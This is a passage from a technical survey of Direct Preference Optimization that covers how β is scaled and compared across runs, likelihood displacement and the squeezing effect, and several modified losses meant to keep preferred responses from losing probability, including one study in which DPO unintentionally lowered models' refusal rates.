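With Bradley–Terry labels in both orders, these weights change the best margin from h to c × h, which has the same effect on the gap as dividing β by c. For example, if h is 0.2 and c is 2, the ideal gap at β = 0.1 grows from 2 nats to 4. With only one label per pair, no positive weight makes the best margin finite, so the weights affect only the course of training.

To keep training stable, Rho sets the weight to 1 for labels that strongly contradict the reward model. This exception removes most of the intended damping at the optimum. For an easy pair with h = 3 and c = 0.5, the best margin is 2.85, whereas it would be 1.5 without the exception. In Rho's experiments, the larger gains likewise came from amplifying hard pairs. On a summarisation task with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method's net win rate over β-DPO was about 5% at standard sampling temperatures and 11.3%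 when sampling was more random.

Lee and colleagues' ε-DPO chooses β separately for each pair. It combines the outputs of the current policy and the reference model to approximate policies trained with a slightly lower and a slightly higher β. If the lower β would separate the two responses better, the method divides the pair's β by 1 + ε. If the higher β would, it divides by 1 − ε, and otherwise it leaves β unchanged. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step. In a later comparison in *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026), ε-DPO had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 19.6% with Llama 3 8B, against 19.2% for DPO, and 19.4% with Qwen3 8B, against 17.2% for DPO.

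**LSC-DPO.** Qu and colleagues want to stop the gradient weight σ(−M) from fading as training goes on. After each step they update β according to

new β = β × exp(−η × (average margin − target margin))

where η controls the speed of adjustment. When the average margin is above the target, β falls, which is the opposite of what β-DPO does when the gap grows. In their experiments this raised the length-controlled win rate from 19.2% to 22.7% with Llama 3 8B and from 17.2% to 22.1% with Qwen3 8B. β-DPO did worse than ordinary DPO on both models. Schedules that changed β in a predetermined way reached at most 20.3% with Llama 3 8B, so adjusting it in response to the margin seems to matter.

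The rule makes the logged margin nearly useless for tracking progress, because it keeps the average margin close to the target. If the target is 0.5 and β falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the margin stays at 0.5 while the log-ratio gap grows from 5 nats to 50.

**Uncertainty-normalised margins.** In ordinary DPO, β both prices divergence from the reference and determines how sharply the loss responds to a given gap. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* separates these roles. In its main version, the number inside σ is

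(M − τ × strength) / q(x)

where the strength is the annotators' rating of how much better y_w is. The coefficient τ sets how large a margin each level of strength requires. A small network predicts q(x), between 0.5 and 2, and a larger q makes the loss less sensitive around the required margin. This suits prompts on which preferences are uncertain, though q may also pick up other sources of error.

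The best results came from a version that also divides each log-ratio by the response's length. With Llama 3.1 8B, it won 68.0% and 65.3% of comparisons with DPO on two sets of prompts, counting ties as half a win. On AlpacaEval, its length-controlled win rate was 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO. Because this version makes several changes to DPO at once, these comparisons can't isolate the effect of separating the roles of β.

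### Published values and comparisons between runs

Published recipes use such different scales that the value of β says little without the formula around it:

| Recipe | β | Change that gives a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Roitman, example for Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1 | 10 nats |
| *TrueBrief* | 0.5 | 2 nats |
| He and colleagues | 0.03 to 0.3, set for each pair | 33 to 3.3 nats |
| *Agentic-DPO* | 0.008, divided by the square root of the longer response's length | 1,250 nats if that response has 100 tokens |
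| Apertus 1.5, fixed-data stage | 25, with length normalisation | 0.04 nats per token |

A β of 0.1 is a common starting point, and both Roitman and Zou et al. pair it with a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7. TrueBrief uses 0.5, chosen after trying values from 0.2 to 0.6, but the faithfulness scores only ranged from 0.634 to 0.651. β is best tuned together with the learning rate and the length of training, since a short sweep can favour a value that would do worse in a longer run.

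Length normalisation makes a β of 25 less extreme than it looks. If the loss divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, and both responses have 200 tokens, a β of 25 is equivalent to a β of 25/200, or 0.125, without normalisation.

When the lengths differ, the normalised margin no longer determines the log-ratio gap. Suppose y_w has 400 tokens and has lost 40 nats, while y_l has 100 tokens and has lost 20. Per token, y_w has lost 0.1 nats and y_l 0.2, so at β = 25 the normalised margin is 2.5, well in favour of y_w. But the gap between the full log-ratios is −20 nats, so the odds of y_l against y_w have risen by a factor of almost 500 million. Applying the probability formulas to such a run therefore requires the unnormalised log-ratios.

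Margins from ordinary DPO runs with different β should be divided by β before they are compared. A run with a margin of 1 at β = 0.1 has a gap of 10 nats, whereas one with a margin of 2 at β = 0.5 has a gap of only 4, so the first has reduced the odds of y_l against y_w by a factor about 400 times as large. The undivided margins are still the right ones for comparing how confidently each implicit reward predicts a judge's choice.

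If β varies between pairs, each pair's margin has to be divided by its own β before averaging. Two pairs with a margin of 0.6 each, one at β = 0.03 and the other at β = 0.3, have gaps of 20 and 2 nats, for an average of 11. Dividing the average margin by the average β would give 3.6.

Both runs should also be scored on the same pairs and against the same reference model. If their reference models differ, it is better to compare the two trained models on log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x), which involves neither β nor a reference model.

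## What training does to both probabilities

Training often changes the probability of the preferred response from its value under the reference model, although the simplest way to turn a margin into a probability assumes that it stays the same. On the held-out pairs for zephyr-7b-beta, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by an average of 45 nats, and the margin was positive only because that of the dispreferred responses fell by 83.

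Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log probability of the preferred responses while the loss decreases during training.

### The effect of one gradient step

Let g_w be the gradient of log π_θ(y_w|x) with respect to the model's parameters, and g_l the gradient of log π_θ(y_l|x). Each gradient points in the direction that raises its response's log probability fastest. A plain gradient-descent step on one pair changes the parameters by

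s × (g_w − g_l), where s = learning rate × β × σ(−M)

For a small step, the change in any log probability is the inner product of its own gradient with this change in the parameters:

change in log π_θ(y_w|x) ≈ s × (|g_w|² − g_w·g_l)

change in log π_θ(y_l|x) ≈ s × (g_w·g_l − |g_l|²)

change in the log-ratio gap ≈ s × |g_w − g_l|²

The last line is a squared length, so it is never negative. The other two can be positive or negative, depending on the overlap g_w·g_l, which measures how much a change that raises the probability of one response also raises the probability of the other. The overlap is often positive, because two answers to the same prompt share a language, a topic and many phrases.

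| \|g_w\|² | \|g_l\|² | g_w·g_l | Change in preferred, ÷ s | Change in dispreferred, ÷ s | Change in gap, ÷ s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 | 2 |

The gap grows by the same amount in every row, so these steps cannot be distinguished from a log of margins alone. With no overlap, the preferred response gains probability and the dispreferred one loses it. In the middle row both lose probability, because the overlap is larger than |g_w|². In the bottom row both gain. A small step on one pair cannot lower the preferred response and raise the dispreferred one, because the overlap would have to exceed both |g_w|² and |g_l|², and it is at most |g_w| × |g_l|.

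Text to which the model assigns low probability tends to have a longer gradient. When the model gives a token a probability near 1, the gradient with respect to the token scores is close to zero, whereas for a very unlikely token its squared length is about 1 or more. One might therefore expect the case in the middle row when the dispreferred response comes from a weaker model and reads unlike anything the trained model would write.

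The formulas do not account for Adam, which rescales each parameter's update and so changes the inner products. They also omit the other pairs in a batch, whose updates change the probability of each response, so the gap for one pair can shrink while the average gap grows.

### Why the loss permits it

The DPO loss depends on the two probabilities only through the margin. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the model can set each response's probability separately. In that case, a policy minimises the loss whenever it gives the dispreferred responses zero probability and the preferred ones any probability above zero. For example, if a prompt has three responses, with the first preferred, the second dispreferred and the third in no pair, the policies (0.98,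 0, 0.02) and (0.001, 0, 0.999) both minimise the loss.

Fisch and colleagues also studied a model simple enough to solve, a "bag of words" that picks each token independently of its neighbours. Suppose that it has a vocabulary of ten words, all equally likely at first, and that the pair is "the soup is good" over "the soup is bad". The three shared words cancel in g_w − g_l, so training only raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad". The table gives log probabilities in nats:

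| Log-ratio gap | "the soup is good" | "the soup is bad" | "good good good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.2 | −9.2 | −9.2 |
| 2.3 | −8.6 | −10.9 | −5.2 |
| 10 | −15.2 | −25.2 | −0.2 |

The preferred sentence's log-probability rises a little at first and then falls by six nats, because every increase in the probability of "good" reduces that of "the", "soup" and "is". By the last row, the model writes "good good good good" 81% of the time. Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability falls throughout training. The bound starts at 1, so the probability can still rise early on. Real language models take word order into account, so they won't necessarily fail this way, but the example shows that displacement can occur in a small model with correct labels.

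Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*. They argue that the loss lowers the probability of the dispreferred response more strongly than it raises that of the preferred one. They divide each response's probability by its reference probability to get x₁ (preferred) and x₂ (dispreferred), then differentiate the loss with respect to each. The slope for x₁ is x₂/x₁ times as steep as the slope for x₂. This ratio equals exp(−M/β), so at a margin M of 1 and β = 0.1 it is 0.000045.

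But the imbalance depends on the choice of variable. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) differentiates with respect to the probabilities themselves and gets the ratio π_θ(y_l|x)/π_θ(y_w|x). For the toy prompt, where the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the dispreferred one 0.49, this ratio is 49 at the start of training, which would mean a much stronger pull on the preferred response, while Feng and colleagues' ratio is 1. Differentiating with respect to log probabilities gives slopes that are always equal and opposite.

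Training changes the probabilities only by adjusting the model's parameters, so the chain rule multiplies the slope for x₂ by x₂ itself, which removes the imbalance. If the two gradients have equal lengths, the log probabilities move at the same speed in opposite directions. The probability of the rarer response then changes less, but Feng and colleagues conclude the opposite for a pair whose dispreferred response is already rare. Their argument also assumes that x₁ rises above 1 during training, so it cannot explain why preferred responses lose probability. The dispreferred response's probability does often fall faster than the preferred response's probability moves, but under the first-order formula this happens because the dispreferred response has a longer gradient.

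### Where the probability goes

When both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it. For a small step, the log probability of a third response y changes by s × g_y·(g_w − g_l), so it rises if y's gradient has a larger dot product with the preferred response's gradient than with the dispreferred one's. The average of these changes over all responses, weighted by the model's current probabilities, is zero.

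Suppose that the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.3, the dispreferred one 0.4 and a third response 0.3, and that training moves these to 0.15, 0.02 and 0.83:

| | Preferred | Dispreferred | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Trained model | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Log-ratio, nats | −0.69 | −3.00 | +1.02 |

The log-ratio gap is 2.3 nats. The policy (0.62, 0.08, 0.30) moves probability from the dispreferred response to the preferred one and leaves the third unchanged. It has the same gap and therefore the same loss.

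Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. If the third response in the example is a rewording of the preferred one, the probability of a good answer has risen from 60% to 98%. If it is a rewording of the dispreferred one, the probability of a bad answer has risen from 70% to 85%. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) also found that DPO can shift probability to responses outside the training data, and warns that these may be good or bad. Which responses gain probability depends on the reference model and the size and make-up of the dataset.

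### One prompt and one-word answers

To find out how little it takes to cause displacement, Razin and colleagues trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, repeating this ten times for each pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the runs:

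| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

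When models were trained to prefer Yes to No, the tokens that gained probability were mostly other spellings of Yes, such as "yes" in lower case or "Yes" after a space, so only the spelling of the answer changed. When the two tokens had similar meanings, probability also went to opposite answers. For example, a model trained to prefer No to Never became more likely to answer Yes. Results were similar for models without the initial fine-tuning and for models trained with IPO.

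The cause is how the model scores tokens. It turns the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state, then scores each token by the inner product of the hidden state and that token's vector. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors share.

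Suppose No has the vector (−1, 0), Never (−2, 1) and Yes (1, 0), where the first coordinate represents agreement and the second emphasis. No minus Never is (1, −1). Adding this difference to the hidden state changes the score of No by −1, of Never by −3 and of Yes by +1. No, the preferred response, gains two points on Never, but Yes also gains two points on No.

Razin and colleagues' theorem for single tokens is the first-order formula written in terms of these vectors. The preferred token's probability rises less, or falls more, the more its vector overlaps with the dispreferred token's, and the more the vectors of other likely tokens point in the direction from the dispreferred vector to the preferred one. Training also changes the token vectors, and this change always raises the preferred token's probability. Displacement occurs when the movement of the hidden state lowers that probability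 by more than the change in the token vectors raises it.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

The same problem can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more often. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, they sampled two responses from the model and used a judge model to label each as a refusal or not. They always marked a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal, and used a separate reward model to rank two responses of the same type.

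On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. These models were trained only to refuse, whereas safety training usually involves a trade-off with helpfulness.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both sampled responses were refusals. A label on such a pair records which refusal is better worded and contains nothing about whether to refuse. For the whole set R of refusals, the first-order formula becomes

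change in log π_θ(R|x) ≈ s × g_R·(g_w − g_l)

where g_R is the average gradient of the refusals, weighted by their probabilities. If the typical refusal resembles the dispreferred one more than the preferred one, refusals as a group become rarer. Pairs of two non-refusals did damage too. Training on either type alone caused displacement and lowered the refusal rate, much as training on the full dataset had.

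### A score that predicts displacement

Razin and colleagues derived a score for finding the pairs responsible. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) needs just one pass through the model before training. Let H_w be the sum of the model's hidden states over the positions of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the dispreferred response. Then

CHES = H_w·H_l − |H_w|²

This score is the first-order change for the preferred response, with the sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients, so a high score predicts that the response's probability will fall. The derivation treats hidden states as freely adjustable and sets some coefficients to one because they were mostly positive in the models tested, so the score needed experimental support.

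Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, by CHES and took five subsets of 512 pairs each, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. They then trained a model on each subset separately. For all three models they tested, the higher a subset's scores, the more log probability the preferred responses lost. On the lowest-scoring subset, the preferred responses gained log probability.

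In this test, two simpler measures of similarity did not predict which pairs would lower the probability of the preferred response. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, which earlier work had proposed as the cause of the drop. The other compared only the final hidden states. Training on subsets chosen by either measure mostly raised the probability of the preferred responses, whatever the subset's rank.

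The dispreferred response was often the longer one in pairs with high CHES scores and the shorter one in pairs with low scores. If all hidden states pointed in roughly the same direction, H_w and H_l would grow with the token counts n_w and n_l, and CHES would be roughly proportional to n_w × (n_l − n_w), which is positive when the dispreferred response is longer. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden states of different responses were in fact positive.

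Razin and colleagues filtered the refusal data with a length-normalised score to avoid selecting by length. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. In another run, they trained on the original prompts with human-labelled responses from a diverse set of models, and the probability of the preferred responses rose.

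### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study where probability moves when training makes a response less likely. They split the effect of a training step into three factors: the model's current probabilities, the direction of the loss's push, and a measure of how much learning in one context carries over to another. The product of these factors is a token-by-token version of the first-order formula. The analysis assumes that the pattern of carry-over stays fairly stable during training, an assumption they checked on language models and a small image classifier.

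"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" reports that none of the tracked responses became more probable during DPO, even those similar to the preferred one. The lost probability went to the outputs the model already favoured most. The paper calls this shift the squeezing effect. It can arise in any model that turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, as language models do to predict the next token.

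A single token position shows how it works. If a step only pushes the dispreferred token down, and each token's score can change freely, the log probability of any other token y changes in proportion to

π(y) − (sum of all squared probabilities − π(y_l))

Tokens above the threshold in brackets gain and those below it lose. The table applies this to two starting distributions:

| Token | Starting probability | Change | Starting probability | Change |
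|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable alternative | 0.80 | +0.15 | 0.40 | +0.46 |
| Preferred | 0.10 | −0.55 | 0.10 | +0.16 |
| Another | 0.09 | −0.56 | 0.10 | +0.16 |
| Dispreferred | 0.01 | −1.64 | 0.40 | −0.54 |

On the left, the dispreferred token was already unlikely and one token dominated. Pushing it down further takes probability from every token except the dominant one. On the right, the dispreferred token was likely, and its probability goes to all the others. Ren and Sutherland conclude that the effect is worst when the dispreferred text is improbable from the start, as it often is when another model wrote it, and when earlier fine-tuning has concentrated the model's probability on very few outputs. In their experiments, longer fine-tuning before DPO made the falls in probability larger.

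DPO also pushes the preferred response up, and at a single position this outweighs the squeeze. On the left of the table, adding an equal upward push on the preferred token raises its log probability by 0.91 instead of lowering it by 0.55. In this simplified model, the preferred token always gains, whatever the starting probabilities. Squeezing can therefore lower the preferred response only when the two pushes act in different places. They normally do in longer responses, because every position after the first differing word belongs to only one of the two texts. The downward push then acts alone on the dispreferred text, and the parameters that the contexts share carry part of its effect over to the preferred text. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the analysis becomes more complicated when it includes both pushes and the order of tokens.

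Squeezing also does not explain Razin and colleagues' results with one-word answers. In most of those runs the preferred token started with a probability above 0.95, so it was the dominant token and squeezing would have raised its probability. Squeezing does not seem to be the main cause in the refusal experiment either, because the model wrote both responses itself and neither is likely to have started with a very low probability. Squeezing fits pairs whose dispreferred text the model would hardly ever write, while overlap between hidden states can lower the preferred response's probability even when the model often writes such text.

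Two later experiments showed the pattern that squeezing predicts. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) measured log probabilities on 500 programming examples every 100 updates. Supervised fine-tuning raised the log probability of the correct programs. DPO lowered it for every type of response the paper tracked, most of all for the dispreferred programs and their variants, while the log probability of the model's most confident output rose.

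Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, give figures for Pythia-410M, a small language model, trained with ordinary DPO on HH-RLHF:

| Type of response | Average change in log probability |
|---|---|
| Preferred | −11.90 |
| Dispreferred | −26.35 |
| Unrelated | −27.55 |
| The model's most confident output | +5.85 |

The log-ratio gap between the preferred and dispreferred responses grew by 14.45 nats, which would normally be considered a success. But unrelated responses, which had not been labelled as dispreferred, lost slightly more probability than the dispreferred ones. The wider gap is therefore not evidence that training specifically lowered the probability of the dispreferred responses.

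The effect varied widely between models. On the same data, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 6.24 nats with Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 with LLaMA-7B, although the two models are about the same size. The LLaMA-7B result is weak evidence that displacement is avoidable, because the log-probability of the dispreferred responses fell by only 0.88 nats, so the model had hardly learned to separate the pairs. On UltraFeedback, the log-probability of LLaMA-7B's preferred responses rose by 1.13 nats.

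Mouiche and Bahi attribute the harm to continuing to push down dispreferred responses after they have become very unlikely, and they modify the loss to weaken this push. Without the modification, their gradient analysis matches the first-order formula. In both, the pushes on the two log probabilities are equal and opposite, and the overlap determines whether the preferred response becomes more or less likely.

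### Two theorems that promise too much

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, multiply the first-order formula by each response's probability to get changes in probability instead of log probability, and correctly derive a test from the result. If g_w is longer than g_l, the preferred response must become more probable, and if g_l is longer, the dispreferred one must become less probable. Neither condition determines what happens to the other response.

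They then claim that the difference between the two probabilities can never shrink. This is true of the difference between log probabilities, but not of the probabilities themselves. In the case where both probabilities fall, the log probabilities change by −0.5s and −2.5s. If the preferred response has a probability of 0.6 and the dispreferred one 0.1, their probabilities fall by about 0.30s and 0.25s, so the difference shrinks. With these changes, it shrinks whenever the preferred response is more than five times as probable as the dispreferred one. The proposed lower bound fails more generally, because the true change is smaller than the bound whenever the overlap is positive and the probabilities differ.

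Jian and colleagues also state that if the preferred response loses probability, the model's most probable output gains it. The formula guarantees only that some output gains probability. Whether the most probable output gains depends on its own gradient, and it cannot gain if it is itself the preferred response, as was the case in most of the one-word experiments.

In one experiment, researchers asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 11 × 12 and sampled 500 responses. They used five correct responses as preferred and five incorrect ones as dispreferred, leaving the model's most probable output out of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of the preferred responses and lowered that of the dispreferred ones, but it also raised the probability of the omitted output. This illustrates how a response can become more probable without appearing in any pair, although the experiment used only one prompt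 and did not show preferred responses losing probability.

A theorem by Kim and colleagues errs in the opposite direction. It predicts that a small step raises a response's probability whenever that response wins more often in the data than the model predicts. With a single label for each pair, the preferred response wins every time, while the model's prediction is always below 100%, so the theorem rules out displacement. It does so because its formula keeps the |g_w|² term and drops the overlap, as if each response had its own parameters. Yet Kim and colleagues had found that a step on one pair also raises the probability of a paraphrase of the preferred response.

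Their experiments show what the omission costs. After a step on one pair, the preferred response rose and the dispreferred one fell, as predicted. After a step on a whole batch of pairs, many preferred responses fell. Kim and colleagues put this down to similarities in meaning between responses, which is a description in words of the missing inner products. For a batch, the change in one preferred response is

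Σ_j s_j × g_w·(g_w,j − g_l,j)

where j runs over all the pairs. A response can lose probability because it resembles the dispreferred response to a different prompt, even if its own pair would have raised it. Razin and colleagues likewise show that additional pairs can deepen the fall, and not only when their labels contradict each other.

### When displacement is harmless

A fall in the preferred response's probability is not a concern if equally good answers take its place. A training pair contains only one of the many possible wordings of a good answer. If the preferred text loses 10 nats of log probability while its paraphrases become more likely, a user would see no difference. Displacement can even be correct, since the optimal policy lowers the preferred response's probability when much better answers exist. Any policy that differs from the reference model also lowers the average log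 probability of text drawn from the reference model.

Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved many models at following general instructions, so displacement is probably often harmless there. Such prompts usually have many acceptable answers, and the preferred one may be no better than those that replace it. The risk is greater when only a narrow range of answers is good and the likely alternatives are the opposite of what is wanted. Examples include harmful requests that the model should refuse, yes-or-no questions, and problems with one correct result.

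Arithmetic gives mixed evidence. Jian and colleagues tested two small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO as well |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 44.3% | 35.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 50.5% | 49.6% |

In a separate measurement with the Qwen model, the probability of the preferred responses rose slowly at first and then fell, while that of the dispreferred responses fell throughout. Displacement may explain the nine-point loss of accuracy, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because the accuracy figures don't show which answers became more probable.

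## Changing the loss to hold the preferred response in place

Someone who finds that preferred responses are losing probability can change the loss, change the pairs, or decide that the fall does no harm. Since 2024 researchers have proposed many losses meant to stop the fall. Under all of them, for a given reference model, the margin and β fix the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses. If a new loss makes the preferred response twice as probable as DPO would at the same margin, it also makes the dispreferred response twice as probable.

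The example with reference probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 shows what this costs. Both policies below have a log-ratio gap of 2.3 nats:

| Policy | Preferred | Dispreferred | Third | Bad answers if the third is good | Bad answers if the third is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 2% | 85% |
| Pair keeps its total of 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 8% | 38% |

Keeping the pair's total probability fixed makes the known bad response, y_l, four times as likely as it is under displacement, but it also keeps the third response at 30%, which matters a great deal if that response is bad. Training would have to widen the gap to 3.8 nats to keep the total and also push y_l down to 0.02. Holding y_w up helps stop unwanted third responses from gaining probability, but it does not by itself suppress y_l any further.

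Most of the new losses work by changing the relative strength of DPO's two pushes. Suppose that a small step pushes the preferred response up with strength a and the dispreferred one down with strength b. With g_w and g_l as the gradients of the two log probabilities, the changes are proportional to

preferred: a|g_w|² − b g_w·g_l

dispreferred: a g_w·g_l − b|g_l|²

In DPO, a = b. When the overlap g_w·g_l is positive, increasing a pushes up the probability of the preferred response, but also that of the dispreferred one. The formulas below use α and λ as each paper defines them, so their meanings differ between losses.

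### The added likelihood term and DPO-Positive

An early remedy was to add ordinary supervised training on the preferred response. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

loss = −log σ(M) − α log π_θ(y_w|x) / |y_w|

where |y_w| is the number of tokens in y_w. They sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem from Llama-2-70B-chat and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. After one round of training, plain DPO solved 61.8% of the test problems and the new loss 73.1%. The preferred solutions lost log probability under DPO and gained it with the added term, while the margin grew in both cases. Supervised training on the preferred solutions alone reached only 65.2%, and it made the incorrect solutions more probable as well.

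With the term added, the loss for a single pair is now lowest when the preferred response has a probability of 1, but the term does not put a lower bound on π_θ(y_w|x).

*Rethinking DPO* objects that the added likelihood term comes to outweigh the DPO term. The DPO push fades as the margin grows but the likelihood push does not, and the paper estimates that the likelihood push is at least ten times the DPO push at β = 0.1 and α = 1. That estimate assumes the likelihood term is not divided by response length. Pang and colleagues do divide it, so a 200-token response starts with a likelihood push of 0.005, against 0.05 from DPO, and the two are equal only at a margin of about 2.9. The objection therefore applies more to long training runs than to short ones. Roitman explains that the term can be added in Hugging Face's software by listing "sft" as a second loss beside the DPO loss. A weight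 copied from a paper will have a different effect if only one of the two implementations divides by length.

The term is still in use. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO with the term beat plain DPO at reducing social sycophancy. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that a similar term largely kept the probability of preferred responses from falling, but the model still got worse at some tasks. That study had no run without the term, so it is unclear how much displacement the term prevented.

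Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, also in 2024. It subtracts a penalty from the margin, but only when the preferred response is below its reference probability:

loss = −log σ(M − λ max(0, −r̂(x, y_w)))

Below that point, the loss pushes the preferred response up 1 + λ times as strongly as it pushes the dispreferred response down, or six times as strongly with the original setting of λ = 5. If the preferred response has lost probability, the pair's loss can then be lower than at the start only if the dispreferred response has lost more than six times as many nats. The average changes for zephyr-7b-beta would not meet this condition, because the dispreferred response's drop of 83 nats is less than twice as large as the preferred response's drop of 45.

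*Rethinking DPO* points out that the DPO-Positive loss, like DPO's, can still reach its minimum by driving the probability of y_l to zero without raising that of y_w. In the paper's toy experiment, DPO-Positive kept the probabilities of the preferred responses from falling but in one case hardly raised them.

### Bounded-DPO and its floor

*Rethinking DPO* proposes a different remedy, Bounded-DPO. It replaces the policy's probability for the dispreferred response with a mixture of the policy and the reference model:

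π_mix(y_l|x) = λ π_θ(y_l|x) + (1 − λ) π_ref(y_l|x)

loss = −log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_mix(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

The mixture stays above (1 − λ) times the reference probability, however rare the dispreferred response y_l becomes. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, reducing the probability of y_l to zero while leaving that of the preferred response y_w unchanged lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.659. Any further reduction has to come from raising the probability of y_w.

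This leads to a floor. If the loss on the pair is no higher than it was at the start, then

π_θ(y_w|x) ≥ (1 − λ) π_ref(y_w|x)

With λ = 0.5, the preferred response can lose at most half its probability, or 0.69 nats. The proof covers a dataset with one pair and a loss that never rises. With thousands of pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, and the floor then doesn't apply to those pairs. The floor also allows third responses to gain a lot of probability. In the example, the policy (0.15, 0, 0.85) satisfies the floor.

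The drawback is that Bounded-DPO pushes y_l down only weakly. At λ = 0.5, the downward push starts at half the strength of the upward one and falls to about a twentieth of it once the dispreferred response has lost 3 nats of log-probability. On a 200-token response, that is only 0.015 nats per token. From then on, Bounded-DPO is close to supervised training on the preferred response, with a weight that fades as y_w becomes more probable. With one pair, its loss is lowest when the preferred response has a probability of 1, as with the loss that has the added likelihood term.

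Even so, Bounded-DPO stayed closest to the reference model in the paper's stress test, which trained a small Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. The KL divergence was 177 for Bounded-DPO, 240 for DPO-Positive, 347 with the added likelihood term and 372 for DPO. The benchmark results, each from a single run, were closer together:

| Loss | Instruction following, 0.5B model | Instruction following, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
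|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

### BPO and its inequality

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, replace the margin with whichever of the two responses has made less progress:

loss = −log σ(min(r̂(x, y_w), −α r̂(x, y_l)))

This is Balanced Preference Optimization. At any moment it pushes on only one response, either raising y_w or lowering y_l, and a smaller α asks for a larger fall in y_l. Their theorem says that once the minimum has reached some value γ,

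π_θ(y_w|x) ≥ π_ref(y_w|x) exp(γ/β)

The inequality follows directly from the definition of the minimum, and it does not show that training will reach γ on any given pair. Sun and colleagues present it as a guarantee against displacement, which goes too far. But the minimum is a useful quantity to log. The same reasoning bounds the dispreferred response:

π_θ(y_l|x) ≤ π_ref(y_l|x) exp(−γ/(αβ))

A positive minimum therefore means that the preferred response has become more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, whereas a positive DPO margin does not guarantee either change.

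With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, BPO averaged 46.7% over five mathematics benchmarks and DPO averaged 41.0%, a gain of 5.7 points. The abstract reports a gain of 11.7 points over DPO, but it measures from 35.0%, the score of the untrained base model. AIME 2024 accounts for 4.7 of the 5.7 points. Accuracy on that benchmark rose from 6.7% with DPO to 30.0% with BPO, a difference of seven problems out of 30.

BPO's 46.7% also depends on its hinge loss, which has zero gradient once the minimum reaches 1. With DPO's logistic loss, BPO scored 44.5%, slightly below the 44.9% for DPO-Positive. This weakens Sun and colleagues' argument that DPO-Positive's extra constraint leads to worse results. BPO still beat DPO on all four models they tested, scoring 28.9% against DPO's 18.8% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

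### DPO-Shift

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the dispreferred response's reward by a number f between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − f r̂(x, y_l))

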